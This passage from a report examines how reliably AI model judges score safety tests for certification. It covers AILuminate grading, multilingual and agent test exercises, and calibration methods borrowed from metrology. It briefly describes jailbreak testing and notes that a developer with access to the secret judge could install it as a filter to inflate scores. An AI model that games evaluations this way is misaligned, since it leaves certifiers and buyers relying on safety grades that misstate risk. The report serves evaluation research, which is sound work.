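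Only 23% of the endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) that the team could reach on one large platform returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the reply. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, because a tiny change in the model can then make one of them disappear from the replies. The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a switch to an entirely different model. The endpoints were all cheap, so the rate of change may differ for the larger models that a certifying body would use.

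These checks can detect changes that leave the anchor average unchanged, but they can't show whether any verdict has changed. The body should send the checks through the same client it uses for real requests. A check sent straight to the model would have missed the extra text in Ferrara's calls. Logging the number of input tokens would have revealed that text immediately.

An occasional check can still miss a fault that affects only some requests. The 2026 paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A fault that shifts scores by 0.1 on 16% of requests moves the average by only 0.016.

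### What to do after an alarm

When the anchors raise an alarm, the body should stop making certification decisions with that judge and save all its raw outputs. It should then score the full anchor set again to check whether the change is real, since some alarms will be false. The body's logs may show the cause, such as a new client version, longer inputs or more outputs that the parser can't read.

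If restoring the old client or setting also restores the old verdicts, the body can resume testing once the anchors match their baseline again. If the provider has changed the model, the body has a new judge and must qualify it. The audit of about 200 calls that Zhang and Yang propose can show what kind of change it was, but the old judge may no longer be available for comparison, in which case the body has to use the stored verdicts instead.

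When a control sample fails, US regulations require a medical laboratory to evaluate all patient results from the failed run "and since the last acceptable test run", according to FindLaw's *§ 42.493.1282 Standard*. Another standard, quoted in Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*, requires laboratories to re-examine only "relevant" patient samples, which leaves more to their judgement.

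The stricter rule suits certification better. The body should review every decision, including refusals, that relied on the judge since its last acceptable anchor check. Starting from the date of the alarm could miss affected decisions, because an alarm can come hundreds of responses after the change. A lack of earlier alarms doesn't count as an acceptable check, since the accounts may have been rising slowly for weeks. A good solution is to score the full anchor set immediately before and after each system's test, much as Sunkavalli did with 12 fixed essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. If both checks match the baseline, a later alarm is normally no reason to reopen that certificate.

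The decisions to review first are certificates if the judge has been flagging too little, and refusals if it has been flagging too much. Suppose a judge believed to have a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% flagged 7% of a system's responses. The system passed because 7% was below the 7.5% threshold from the earlier worked example, which used a tolerance of 5%. The certification body then learns that the false alarm rate had already fallen to 3% before the test. With the corrected rate, the estimated unsafe rate rises from 2.4% to 4.6% and the threshold falls to about 6%, so the system should not have passed.

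The certificate in this example was wrong because the judge had become more accurate and the body still corrected for false alarms that no longer occurred. A fall in sensitivity to 80% would have raised the estimate only to 2.7%. The body therefore has to recalculate each result with the judge's new error rates, which it can do without retesting the system if it has kept the responses and verdicts.

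## Reports from testing programmes that use model judges

Several testing programmes publish safety results that depend on model judges. AILuminate comes closest to issuing a certificate, because it condenses a chatbot's results into a single grade for buyers and managers. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, created AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, another nonprofit.

Version 1.0, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories. Five categories concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five cover non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only for some products. Each prompt is written as if by either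 a naive user who asks directly or one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test does not simulate expert attackers or include conversations longer than one exchange.

The official prompts are secret. Developers can practise on another 12,000 prompts from the same pool, and MLCommons keeps more in reserve in case systems start to learn the official ones.

### A secret panel of judges

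AILuminate's judge is an ensemble of models, and software combines their verdicts into one label. Some of the models are open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further for this test, and others are general-purpose language models with a judging prompt. The team considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis-Guard and ShieldGemma, among others, but it keeps the final choice, the training data and the rule for combining verdicts secret.

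The secrecy is justified because a developer with access to the judge could install it as a filter. Suppose that 4% of a system's responses are unsafe and that the judge catches 90% of them. The filter would block every response the judge flags, so the measured unsafe rate would fall to zero, but 0.4% of responses would still be unsafe, four times the limit for AILuminate's top grade.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the judge's errors. Ghosh and colleagues chose an ensemble partly so that no single judge could favour its own developer's systems. But a buyer can't tell whether any judge is from the same model family as the system that got a good grade.

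MLCommons built the ensemble in several steps:

1. Several AI systems answered prompts from the practice set.
2. Two contractors had three people label each sampled response as violating or not violating the test's written standard, and the majority label counted.
3. The team used these labels to train the candidate judges.
4. It adjusted each judge's threshold according to how uncertain the judge was.
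5. It chose a combining rule that missed few violations and gave repeatable results.

The measure of uncertainty in step 4 is entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability the judge gives to label c, safe or unsafe. Entropy is about 0.06 when the judge gives one label a probability of 99%, and 0.69, its maximum, when it gives each label 50%. A tester could count a "safe" verdict as unsafe whenever entropy is above 0.5. A "safe" verdict would then count as safe only if the judge gave it a probability of at least 80%.

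People also label a small share of the responses to check the ensemble. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the ensemble's accuracy as "acceptable" but gives no figure. Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of error they have observed, but say only that the false alarm rate is high. They also want clearer instructions for the human annotators and more labels for each response.

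Even a judge that matched these annotators perfectly would apply a narrow standard. For specialised advice, annotators check whether a response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, add a disclaimer and pass. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons commissioned psychiatric experts to find unacceptable responses that ordinary annotators may miss, so some of the original reference labels were probably too lenient.

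### How judge errors change a grade

AILuminate grades most systems against a reference instead of a fixed tolerance. The reference comes from the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the worse of their scores, both overall and for each hazard.

| Grade | Share of responses that the judge flags |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
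| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share |

False alarms add about the same amount to the unsafe-response rates of the tested system and the reference, which moves the ratio of those rates closer to 1. Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms have much less effect on these grades because the same judge also scores the reference, but that reasoning applies only to missed unsafe responses. If the judge missed 10% of them from both systems, both rates would shrink by a tenth and their ratio would stay the same.

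Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, and the reference's true unsafe rate is 1%. The observed-rate formula gives an observed unsafe rate of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01, or 1.89%, for the reference, and 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.035, or about 4.1%, for a system with a true rate of 3.5%. The system is 3.5 times as unsafe as the reference and should be graded Poor, but it is graded Fair because it appears only 2.2 times as unsafe.

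| True unsafe rate | Correct grade | Rate the judge reports | Ratio to the reference | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 1.0% | 0.53 | Good |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 1.4% | 0.72 | Good |
| 1% | Good | 1.9% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 2.8% | 1.47 | Good |
| 3.5% | Poor | 4.1% | 2.18 | Fair |

With this judge, a perfectly safe system would usually get the same grade as one that is twice as unsafe as the reference. A system would need a true rate of about 5.2% to be graded Poor.

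MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells developers who dispute a grade that the large number of prompts limits the effect of false judgements. More prompts do average out random variation, but they would not correct the errors in the table's rates.

MLCommons could correct a relative grade more easily than an absolute rate, because sensitivity cancels out. It would only need to subtract the false alarm rate from both reported rates before dividing: (4.115 − 1) / (1.89 − 1) = 3.5. But the result depends heavily on an accurate false alarm rate. If MLCommons estimated the rate at 0.5% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 2.6 and the system would still be graded Fair. The correction also assumes that the judge raises false alarms equally often on both systems.

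A relative grade doesn't limit how often a system gives unsafe responses. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, an early practice version for Chinese, the Good band for indiscriminate weapons runs from 29.8% to 89.5%. A system could be graded Good even if the judge flagged 89% of its responses on this topic. These limits imply a reference score of about 60%. Either the reference models were very unsafe on these prompts or the judge raised many false alarms, and the grade would be the same in both cases.

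Another weakness of the hazard grades is that AILuminate assigns each violation to the category of the prompt. If a chatbot answers a defamation prompt with advice on committing fraud, the violation counts as defamation. A certificate with claims about individual hazards would need judges that identify the hazard in the response.

### Published error rates that do not fit the scores

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards. The same judge scores a system's responses to ordinary hazardous prompts and to attack versions of them. The Resilience Gap is how much the share of responses judged safe drops under attack.

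For this test, MLCommons did publish the judge's error rates, which were 17.1% "false safe" and 29.7% "false unsafe". If these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe responses respectively, the judge catches 82.9% of unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 29.7% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). MLCommons warns that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

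The judge's published error rates also can't hold across the whole test. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* sets the limits between grades at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, so the reference's score must be about 15.4%. A judge with a false alarm rate of 29.7% would on average flag at least 29.7% of any system's responses. Correcting the reference's score with the published rates gives (0.154 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297), or −27%, which is impossible. Three of the 39 systems were graded Very Good on the ordinary prompts, so the judge flagged no more than 7.7% of their responses.

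The most likely explanation is that people labelled an unusually difficult sample, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. MLCommons may also define its rates differently, for example as shares of the judge's verdicts. Either way, nobody should use the published rates in a correction formula before knowing which responses people labelled and what the denominators are.

Even when the same judge grades both halves of the test, its error rates may change under attack. Suppose 10% of a system's responses are unsafe with or without the attack, and the judge catches 90% of them in both cases. If the attack produces strange but harmless text that raises the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the reported unsafe rate rises from 13.5% to 22.5%. The Resilience Gap is then nine percentage points, although the attack produced no additional unsafe responses. In the actual test, 35 of the 39 systems received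 a lower grade under attack. Many of them probably did become less safe, but to know by how much, testers would have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for ordinary and attack prompts.

### Versions and the planned risk label

MLCommons requires a new test after any change to a system that affects its responses, such as a new system prompt, because it treats the changed system as a different one. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a developer that advertises a grade must state the system, language, benchmark version and date of retrieval, and may compare the grade only with others from the same benchmark, version and language.

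The restriction on languages is sensible. Gemma 2 9b has a grade of Very Good in the English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* and Good in the French edition. Gemma may be less safe in French, but a stronger reference or a harsher judge would also lower its grade.

Developers don't have to state the judge's version, and the judge has changed. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. Goel and colleagues then used an "improved subset" of the version 1.0 ensemble for the jailbreak test. The jailbreak test's safety scores therefore come from a different judge and a selection of the practice prompts, so they aren't comparable with the official version 1.0 scores.

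Goel and colleagues recommend keeping records for auditors, including the judge's configuration, the grade limits, logs of prompts and responses, and hashes to reveal tampering. MLCommons could give the secret ensemble a public version number and publish a hash of its files without revealing which models it contains. Anyone could then see whether two grades came from the same judge. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check the files against the hash and publish the judge's error rates for each hazard.

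Disputes over grades are hard to settle because a developer receives only the final grade report from the official test, with no log of individual prompts. The developer can run a practice test with the same private judge and ask MLCommons to investigate if the two grades differ greatly. This could reveal a fault in the official run, but if the judge is systematically too harsh, both grades will be too low.

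In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backers including KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans for the programme to offer private testing before release, help adapt the benchmark to different regions and industries, and turn the results into a risk label for non-specialists. The announcement sets no maximum error rate for the judge.

The label had not visibly progressed by June 2026. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test by the end of March but still described it as a version 0.5 draft, and its overview of AILuminate did not mention the label. A label would give even less detail than a grade, so it should link to the judge's version and error rates and to the range of grades consistent with those error rates. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's error band can cover several grades.

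### A joint test in ten languages

Public institutes have compared model judges with people more openly. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks.

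An unnamed third model served as the judge, and people from the participating institutes labelled the responses in the languages they knew. The table shows how often the judge and the people disagreed about whether a response was acceptable.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | At most 5% each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
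| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Some of these figures are worse than they look because people accepted most of the responses, an average of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. A judge that accepted everything would therefore disagree with them about 21% of the time, and the judge's result for Japanese was only slightly better. The figures also combine missed harm with false alarms, so we can't use them to calculate the sensitivity that a certificate needs.

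The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The response explained what the hair sample would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotators thought its tone and detail encouraged the test.

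The rule on disclaimers in AILuminate's standard is difficult for a judge to learn because a disclaimer's effect depends on the hazard. A disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable, but it doesn't excuse instructions for a crime. A certifying body should therefore include responses with and without disclaimers in each hazard category of its calibration set.

The Cantonese annotators, who worked in Canada, found that some verdicts depended on local law. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violations, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A judge that followed Canadian law could correctly accept a response that would be a violation elsewhere. The rubric must specify a jurisdiction, or two careful experts could give opposite labels.

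Some of the differences between languages may come from the annotators and translations rather than the judge. Each language had its own annotators, often only a few, and translation quality varied. Japanese annotators may have been stricter than Korean ones, for example. The judge's verdicts may also have influenced the human labels, since participants later asked for the two to be kept apart. If annotators tended to follow the judge, the true disagreement was higher than the table shows.

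### Judging what AI agents do

The network's next exercise tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models acted as agents and each attempted 156 tasks per language, for about 2,800 attempts in total. Two other models judged the complete record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use.

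The larger judge disagreed with the human annotators 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the smaller one 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives averages of about 23% for the larger judge and 28% for the smaller. The smaller judge officially supported only English, which may explain part of its poorer result.

People passed only about 46% of one agent's attempts and 23% of the other's. A judge that failed every attempt would therefore have disagreed with them roughly 35% of the time, and neither judge did much better. In the languages where the judges did worst, they may have done no better. The network concluded that such judges cannot yet reliably replace people in assessing agents.

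Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators marked these attempts as failures because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed them because it had not finished. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators, so a single correction for leniency would have made the Mandarin results worse.

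Some of the disagreement probably came from the judging prompt. The judges first had to classify each task as malicious, as containing a hidden malicious instruction, or as harmless but risky, although the testers already knew the answer. A judge that misclassified a task could then apply the wrong pass criteria. The French team wrote a prompt that asked only about the outcome, and a certifying body should do the same whenever it already knows the task type.

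The pass and fail labels also mixed safety with ability. On harmless but risky tasks, an agent could fail by causing harm, refusing the task or being unable to use a tool. Human annotators could mark attempts they couldn't assess as "not applicable", but the judges could not. The testers left those attempts out of the disagreement rate. In a live test without human annotators, the judge would have to rule on those attempts too, so its performance could be worse than these figures suggest.

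In a side experiment, the Korean team compared models of different sizes without human labels. Larger models usually passed more often, but one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud. The team suggested that the judges had passed some responses from the smaller model that should have failed, or that the larger model was better at carrying out harmful tasks, but it did not establish the cause. Without human labels, a certifying body with the same result would not know whether to reject the larger model or recalibrate the judge.

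### Graders in developers' own reports

AI developers publish their own test results in the system cards they release with new models. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its graders change over time. This warning applies to any comparison between cards, because a lower unsafe rate on a new card may come from a more lenient grader.

A certifying body using a result from a system card should ask the developer for the grader's version record, as described earlier, and the number of human labels behind each error rate. It should also ask which models or training data the grader shares with the system it graded. This matters most when a developer's current model grades its successor, because of self-preference and shared gaps in safety training. If the developer never trained either model to recognise a certain kind of fraud, the new model may help with it and the old one may label that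 help safe. The card would then show no unsafe responses of this kind. A judge from another developer might catch the problem, but people should also label a random sample of the responses the grader passed.

### What the field reports add and which controls they lack

The reports from these programmes describe problems that a study with a fixed answer key would probably have missed, such as a copyright prompt that was invalid in Canada, translated tools that broke and disagreement among annotators about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor. They also show what testing bodies disclose about their judges.

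| Programme | Identity of the judge | Published comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety test | Secret ensemble | No error rates; false alarms described as high |
| AILuminate jailbreak test | Secret subset of that ensemble | 17.1% false safe, 29.7% false unsafe |
| Ten-language test | One unnamed model | Disagreement by language, up to 18.9% |
| Agent test | Two unnamed models | Average disagreement of about 23% and 28% |

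None of the four reports identifies its judge model, so an outsider can't repeat the measurement or find out whether the provider has since changed or retired the model.

The set of published results can also be incomplete. For the French AILuminate test, MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose developers prohibited testing or asked it to leave out their results. If developers withdraw systems they expect to do badly, the published grades will make the industry look safer than it is. They will also give a biased picture of the judge, because they won't show how it handles the withdrawn systems.

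The joint exercises lacked the controls needed to explain the differences in their results. The language, the annotators and the translation quality all changed together, and the main results came from a single run. The agent test had one good control, because both judges scored the same attempts. The shared attempts show that the judges differed, but they don't separate a judge's errors from an annotator's.

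Three additions would make the next exercise much more informative. Bilingual annotators could label the same 100 responses in two languages, which would show whether some national teams are stricter than others. Two people could independently label part of each language's sample, so that testers can compare how often the judge agrees with a person to how often two people agree. Testers could also insert some responses with an obvious correct label, such as a complete refusal or working instructions for a crime. If a judge mislabelled these in Telugu but not in English, the cause would be the judge or the translation, and a Telugu speaker could check the translation.

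## How metrology checks its own instruments

The ten-language exercise could not distinguish a harsh judge from a harsh team of annotators, because nothing linked the teams' standards. Metrologists, who study measurement, have spent more than a century building such links for masses, lengths and blood tests. Some of their methods suit a model judge well, while others rely on a physical unit, which harm does not have.

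### Calibration, adjustment and verification

Staff at calibration laboratories often have to explain how these three acts differ because, according to Quality Magazine, industry mixes up the terms. The third edition of the field's standard vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), describes calibration as two steps. A laboratory first compares an instrument's readings with known values, then uses the comparison to turn later readings into measurement results.

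Suppose a scale shows 1,002 g for a mass of 1,000 g. Calibration records the error and subtracts 2 g from later readings without changing the scale. Adjustment changes the scale so that it shows 1,000 g. Verification checks a requirement, such as a maximum error of 3 g, which this scale meets even before adjustment. Validation also checks whether the requirement suits the intended use, since an error of 3 g is harmless in baking but not in a pharmacy.

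| Act | What it means for a judge |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Estimate sensitivity and the false alarm rate, then correct the observed unsafe rate |
| Adjustment | Change the threshold, prompt or rubric |
| Verification | Check that sensitivity is, for example, at least 85% |
| Validation | Show that 85% is high enough for the certificate's tolerance |

JCGM notes that people often think of the first step alone as calibration. Most agreement studies also take only that step. They report how far a judge's verdicts differ from experts' labels but don't use the difference to correct later results.

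Adjusting an instrument invalidates its earlier calibration, so laboratories put seals over adjustable parts. *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), from the laboratory accreditor IAS, gives "Calibration Void if Broken or Removed" as typical wording for a seal. A hash of an AI judge's prompt, settings and code similarly reveals whether any of them has changed.

### A chain of calibrations

The JCGM calls a measurement metrologically traceable if "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference. For example, a service company might calibrate a shop's scale with masses that a national laboratory calibrated against its own kilogram. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty from the previous one, so the shop's scale can't have less uncertainty than the company's masses.

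A judge's chain would have four links:

1. A written standard says what counts as unsafe.
2. A panel of experts applies the standard to the calibration set.
3. The body compares the judge's verdicts with the panel's labels.
4. The body uses the resulting error rates to correct the unsafe rate of a system under test.

Testing bodies usually document the third link best. If a body publishes its judge's error rates but not how closely its experts agreed, nobody can tell whether a second panel would have produced the same labels. The chain then starts from one panel's opinion instead of the written standard. JCGM also requires laboratories to state when they used the reference, which matters here because experts can change their minds about what is harmful.

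Results are comparable only if they trace back to the same reference. The distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre. By this rule, two certificates based on different written standards of harm are not comparable, however good the judges are.

A judge with a complete traceability chain may still not be good enough. JCGM warns that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough or that no mistakes were made. Even with perfect records, the judge in the earlier worked example would be useless for enforcing a tolerance of 0.5% in the test described there, because its false alarm rate is 5%.

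### An uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists all the sources of uncertainty in a result and shows how they combine. Metrologists estimate some components from the statistics of repeated measurements (Type A evaluation) and others from other information, such as a calibration certificate or an instrument's known drift (Type B evaluation).

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out the standard method for combining uncertainties. As ISOBudgets' *How to Calculate the Combined Uncertainty* summarises it, the laboratory expresses each component of uncertainty as a standard deviation, squares each one, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. This works when the components are independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the laboratory must also include their covariance.

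A recent calculation for the kilogram has just two components. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, needed the uncertainty in 2025 of an average that seven laboratories had measured for a 2019 comparison. The average had an uncertainty of 7.5 µg (millionths of a gram), and the masses that preserved the result might have drifted by about 5 µg since then:

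√(7.5² + 5²) = 9.0 µg

Removing the drift entirely would reduce the total from 9.0 to 7.5 µg. Halving the larger component would reduce it to about 6.3 µg, so money is better spent on the larger component.

For the judge in the earlier example, the three sampling components combine to give a standard error of 1.04 percentage points. All three are Type A, and none covers the possibility that the judge makes different errors on a new system. Suppose past tests suggest that its false alarm rate can differ by up to 3 points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard deviation is then 3/√3, or 1.73 points. Only safe responses can cause false alarms, and 95% of responses are safe at a 5% tolerance, so this adds a component of about 1.65 points. The combined uncertainty is √(1.04² + 1.65²), or 1.95 points.

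This lowers the threshold for passing from an observed rate of 7.5% to about 6%. The body would now refuse the system described earlier, which had a true unsafe rate of 6% but an observed rate of only 7.1%. However, a system now needs a true rate of about 1.2%, instead of 3%, for an even chance of passing. To pass more good systems, the body has to reduce the largest component by labeling responses from each new system.

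### When the reference itself drifts

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it near Paris. NIST, the US national measurement institute, explains that the prototype had a mass of exactly one kilogram with no uncertainty, even though it could gain or lose material like any other object.

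BIPM seldom used the prototype, to protect it from wear. When it compared the prototype with its copies in the 1940s and again around 1990, many of the copies had become heavier relative to it, by roughly 50 µg over a century. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it, because every mass measurement ultimately referred to the prototype (Physics World). In 2014, BIPM found that the six official copies had changed in mass by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the previous check. This was reassuring, but the prototype and its copies could have changed together.

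The 2014 check also found that the unit of mass preserved by BIPM's working standards had drifted 35 µg from the prototype in 22 years. BIPM had used these standards to calibrate other countries' masses between uses of the prototype, and had monitored them by comparing them with one another. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) attributes the changes in the standards to wear. Comparisons within the set could show that one standard had changed relative to the others, but not how much mass they had all lost.

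The error had already reached BIPM's customers. According to CCM (2015), the international committee responsible for mass measurement, BIPM was to update certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013. The committee told national laboratories to consider which of their own customers to inform and which certificates to correct. For many users, the change was too small to matter, because national laboratories' stated uncertainties for one-kilogram calibrations ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg.

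A panel of judges that check one another has the same weakness as the working standards. If they all become more lenient, they will still agree. Human experts who work together for years could also drift together, so a certifying body should sometimes have a new panel relabel old material without seeing the original labels.

BIPM now divides its working standards into three levels, and the less used standards check the more used ones:

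| Level | Number of standards | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once every five years, after cleaning |
| Limited use | 3 | Once a year |
| Current use | 6 | Throughout the year, to calibrate national laboratories' masses |

A certifying body could divide its anchor set in the same way, because anchors also become less reliable when they leak into training data. The body could use one group for routine monitoring, another once a year and a third only when it replaces the judge. Comparing the groups would then reveal a leak, as with the held-back half described earlier.

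### How the regress ends

In 2019, the world's measurement bodies redefined the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency. Until then, the kilogram was the mass of a physical prototype. A laboratory with the right equipment can now produce a kilogram without access to that prototype.

Laboratories use two main methods to realize the kilogram from its definition. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that the laboratory can relate to the Planck constant. The X-ray crystal density method works out the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere and adds up their masses. The two methods share few sources of error, so close agreement between them is strong evidence that both are right.

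Laboratories' results available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. Davidson, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* that the unit of mass would have varied depending on which laboratory produced it. The CCM therefore asked laboratories to use an agreed average, the consensus value, which it updates after each international comparison.

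Stock and Davidson show how CCM reached the latest consensus value. The three most recent comparisons put the kilogram 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below the unit that BIPM maintains, an average of 14.9 µg. CCM limits each change to 5 µg to keep the scale stable, so it raised the adjustment only from 7 µg to 12 µg. It set the uncertainty at 20 µg because that is typical of a single well-developed experiment, although the calculated uncertainty of the average was only 4.7 µg. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) gives 1 March 2026 as the starting date and lists ten participating institutes. BIPM's report on the latest comparison explains that the arrangement will end when CCM decides that the experiments agree well enough.

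The chain of checks therefore ends with a definition that people chose, backed by independent experiments and regular comparisons, rather than with a measurement that nobody can question. Where laboratories still disagree, they state an uncertainty large enough to cover most of the disagreement.

For an AI judge, the written standard of harm would serve as the definition, and separate expert panels would replace the experiments. Each panel would label the same responses without seeing the others' labels. The certifying body could use the combined labels as its reference and include the panels' disagreement in its uncertainty budget. Model judges are poor substitutes for these panels because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

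CCM's limit on each change held back 2.9 µg of the calculated change, well below the stated uncertainty of 20 µg. A similar limit would be riskier in safety testing. If expert panels concluded that a kind of response was far more dangerous than they had thought, the limit would force the body to keep using a standard it knew to be too lenient.

### Recalibration intervals

A single calibration gives only "a one-time reference of uncertainty", according to NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019). The usual international guidance on when to recalibrate is ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007). ILAC coordinates laboratory accreditation, and OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, writes model rules for instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps.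 The 2022 edition also applies to certification bodies that use measuring equipment, according to the scope of GSO's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2025), a Gulf standard based on that edition.

The simplest method is the staircase. The laboratory lengthens the interval between calibrations each time the instrument is within its permitted error, and shortens it otherwise. AASHTO re:source, a US programme for construction materials laboratories, points out that each change depends on only one calibration, and that a faulty instrument may stay in use until the next one.

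A laboratory with a longer record can calculate the recalibration interval from the drift. When BIPM cleaned its exceptional-use standards after about five years, it removed 9 µg of contamination, or 1.8 µg per year. Stock used this rate to estimate corrections for the current-use standards, assuming they had collected dirt steadily at a similar rate. At 1.8 µg per year, a laboratory that could accept a change of 5 µg would have to recalibrate its standard within 2.8 years.

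Neither method works well for a hosted judge, because its past stability is little help in predicting the provider's next update. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models and found 36 likely changes in a little over four months. If changes occur at random and at the same rate for every model, a judge has about a 17% chance of changing in any period of that length, even after two years without a change. The certifying body therefore needs to run anchor checks around every test, not only on a schedule.

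The staircase suits a frozen judge with open weights better. The judge's files don't wear out, but its calibration becomes outdated as new systems produce different responses. The body could start by having experts label responses from new systems every three months. If sensitivity and the false alarm rate stayed within their limits in every hazard category, it could wait six months before the next round. It should return to three months after any failure, and recalibrate immediately when it first tests a new kind of system, such as an agent.

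### Proficiency tests between laboratories

In a proficiency test, several laboratories measure the same item independently, and an organiser compares their results. The comparison often uses the E_n score:

E_n = (first result − second result) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

The second result is usually the organiser's reference value, but the formula can also compare two laboratories' results. U is the expanded uncertainty, normally twice the standard uncertainty. A score between −1 and 1 means the stated uncertainties can explain the difference.

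In the 2021 comparison of kilogram experiments, Canada's NRC was 3.8 µg above BIPM's maintained unit, with an expanded uncertainty of 22.4 µg. Germany's PTB was 46.3 µg below it, with an expanded uncertainty of 28.4 µg. If their errors were independent, the score is

E_n = (3.8 + 46.3) / √(22.4² + 28.4²) = 50.1 / 36.2 = 1.4

The laboratories disagreed by more than their uncertainties could explain, so at least one had probably missed a source of error. The score falls to 0.8 on the 2024 results.

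A laboratory can also get a good score by stating a large uncertainty. In 2021, the result from France's LNE was 94 µg away from PTB's, almost twice as far as NRC's, but LNE's E_n score against PTB was only 0.4 because its stated uncertainty was so large. The organiser of a proficiency test should therefore set a maximum uncertainty, which metrologists call the target uncertainty, as well as a maximum score.

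An organiser could test certifying bodies by sending each the same stored responses and keeping the expert labels secret. Each body would run its own judge and report a corrected unsafe rate with its uncertainty. A score outside −1 to 1 would suggest that the body's uncertainty budget had left something out. The organiser should calculate separate scores for sensitivity and the false alarm rate, since errors in the two can cancel out in the unsafe rate. The ten-language exercise was not a test of this kind, because every team used the same judge and had different responses to label.

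### Reference material that behaves like real samples

A reference material is commutable if measurement methods agree or differ on it in the same way as they do on real samples. In clinical chemistry, for example, laboratories measure creatinine in blood to check how well a patient's kidneys work. A manufacturer may freeze-dry the serum in a control sample or add preservatives to it, which can disturb one method of measuring creatinine but not another.

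In this invented example, the true value is 100 in every sample:

| Sample | Method A | Method B | Method B after "correction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's blood | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Control sample | 100 | 110 | 100 |

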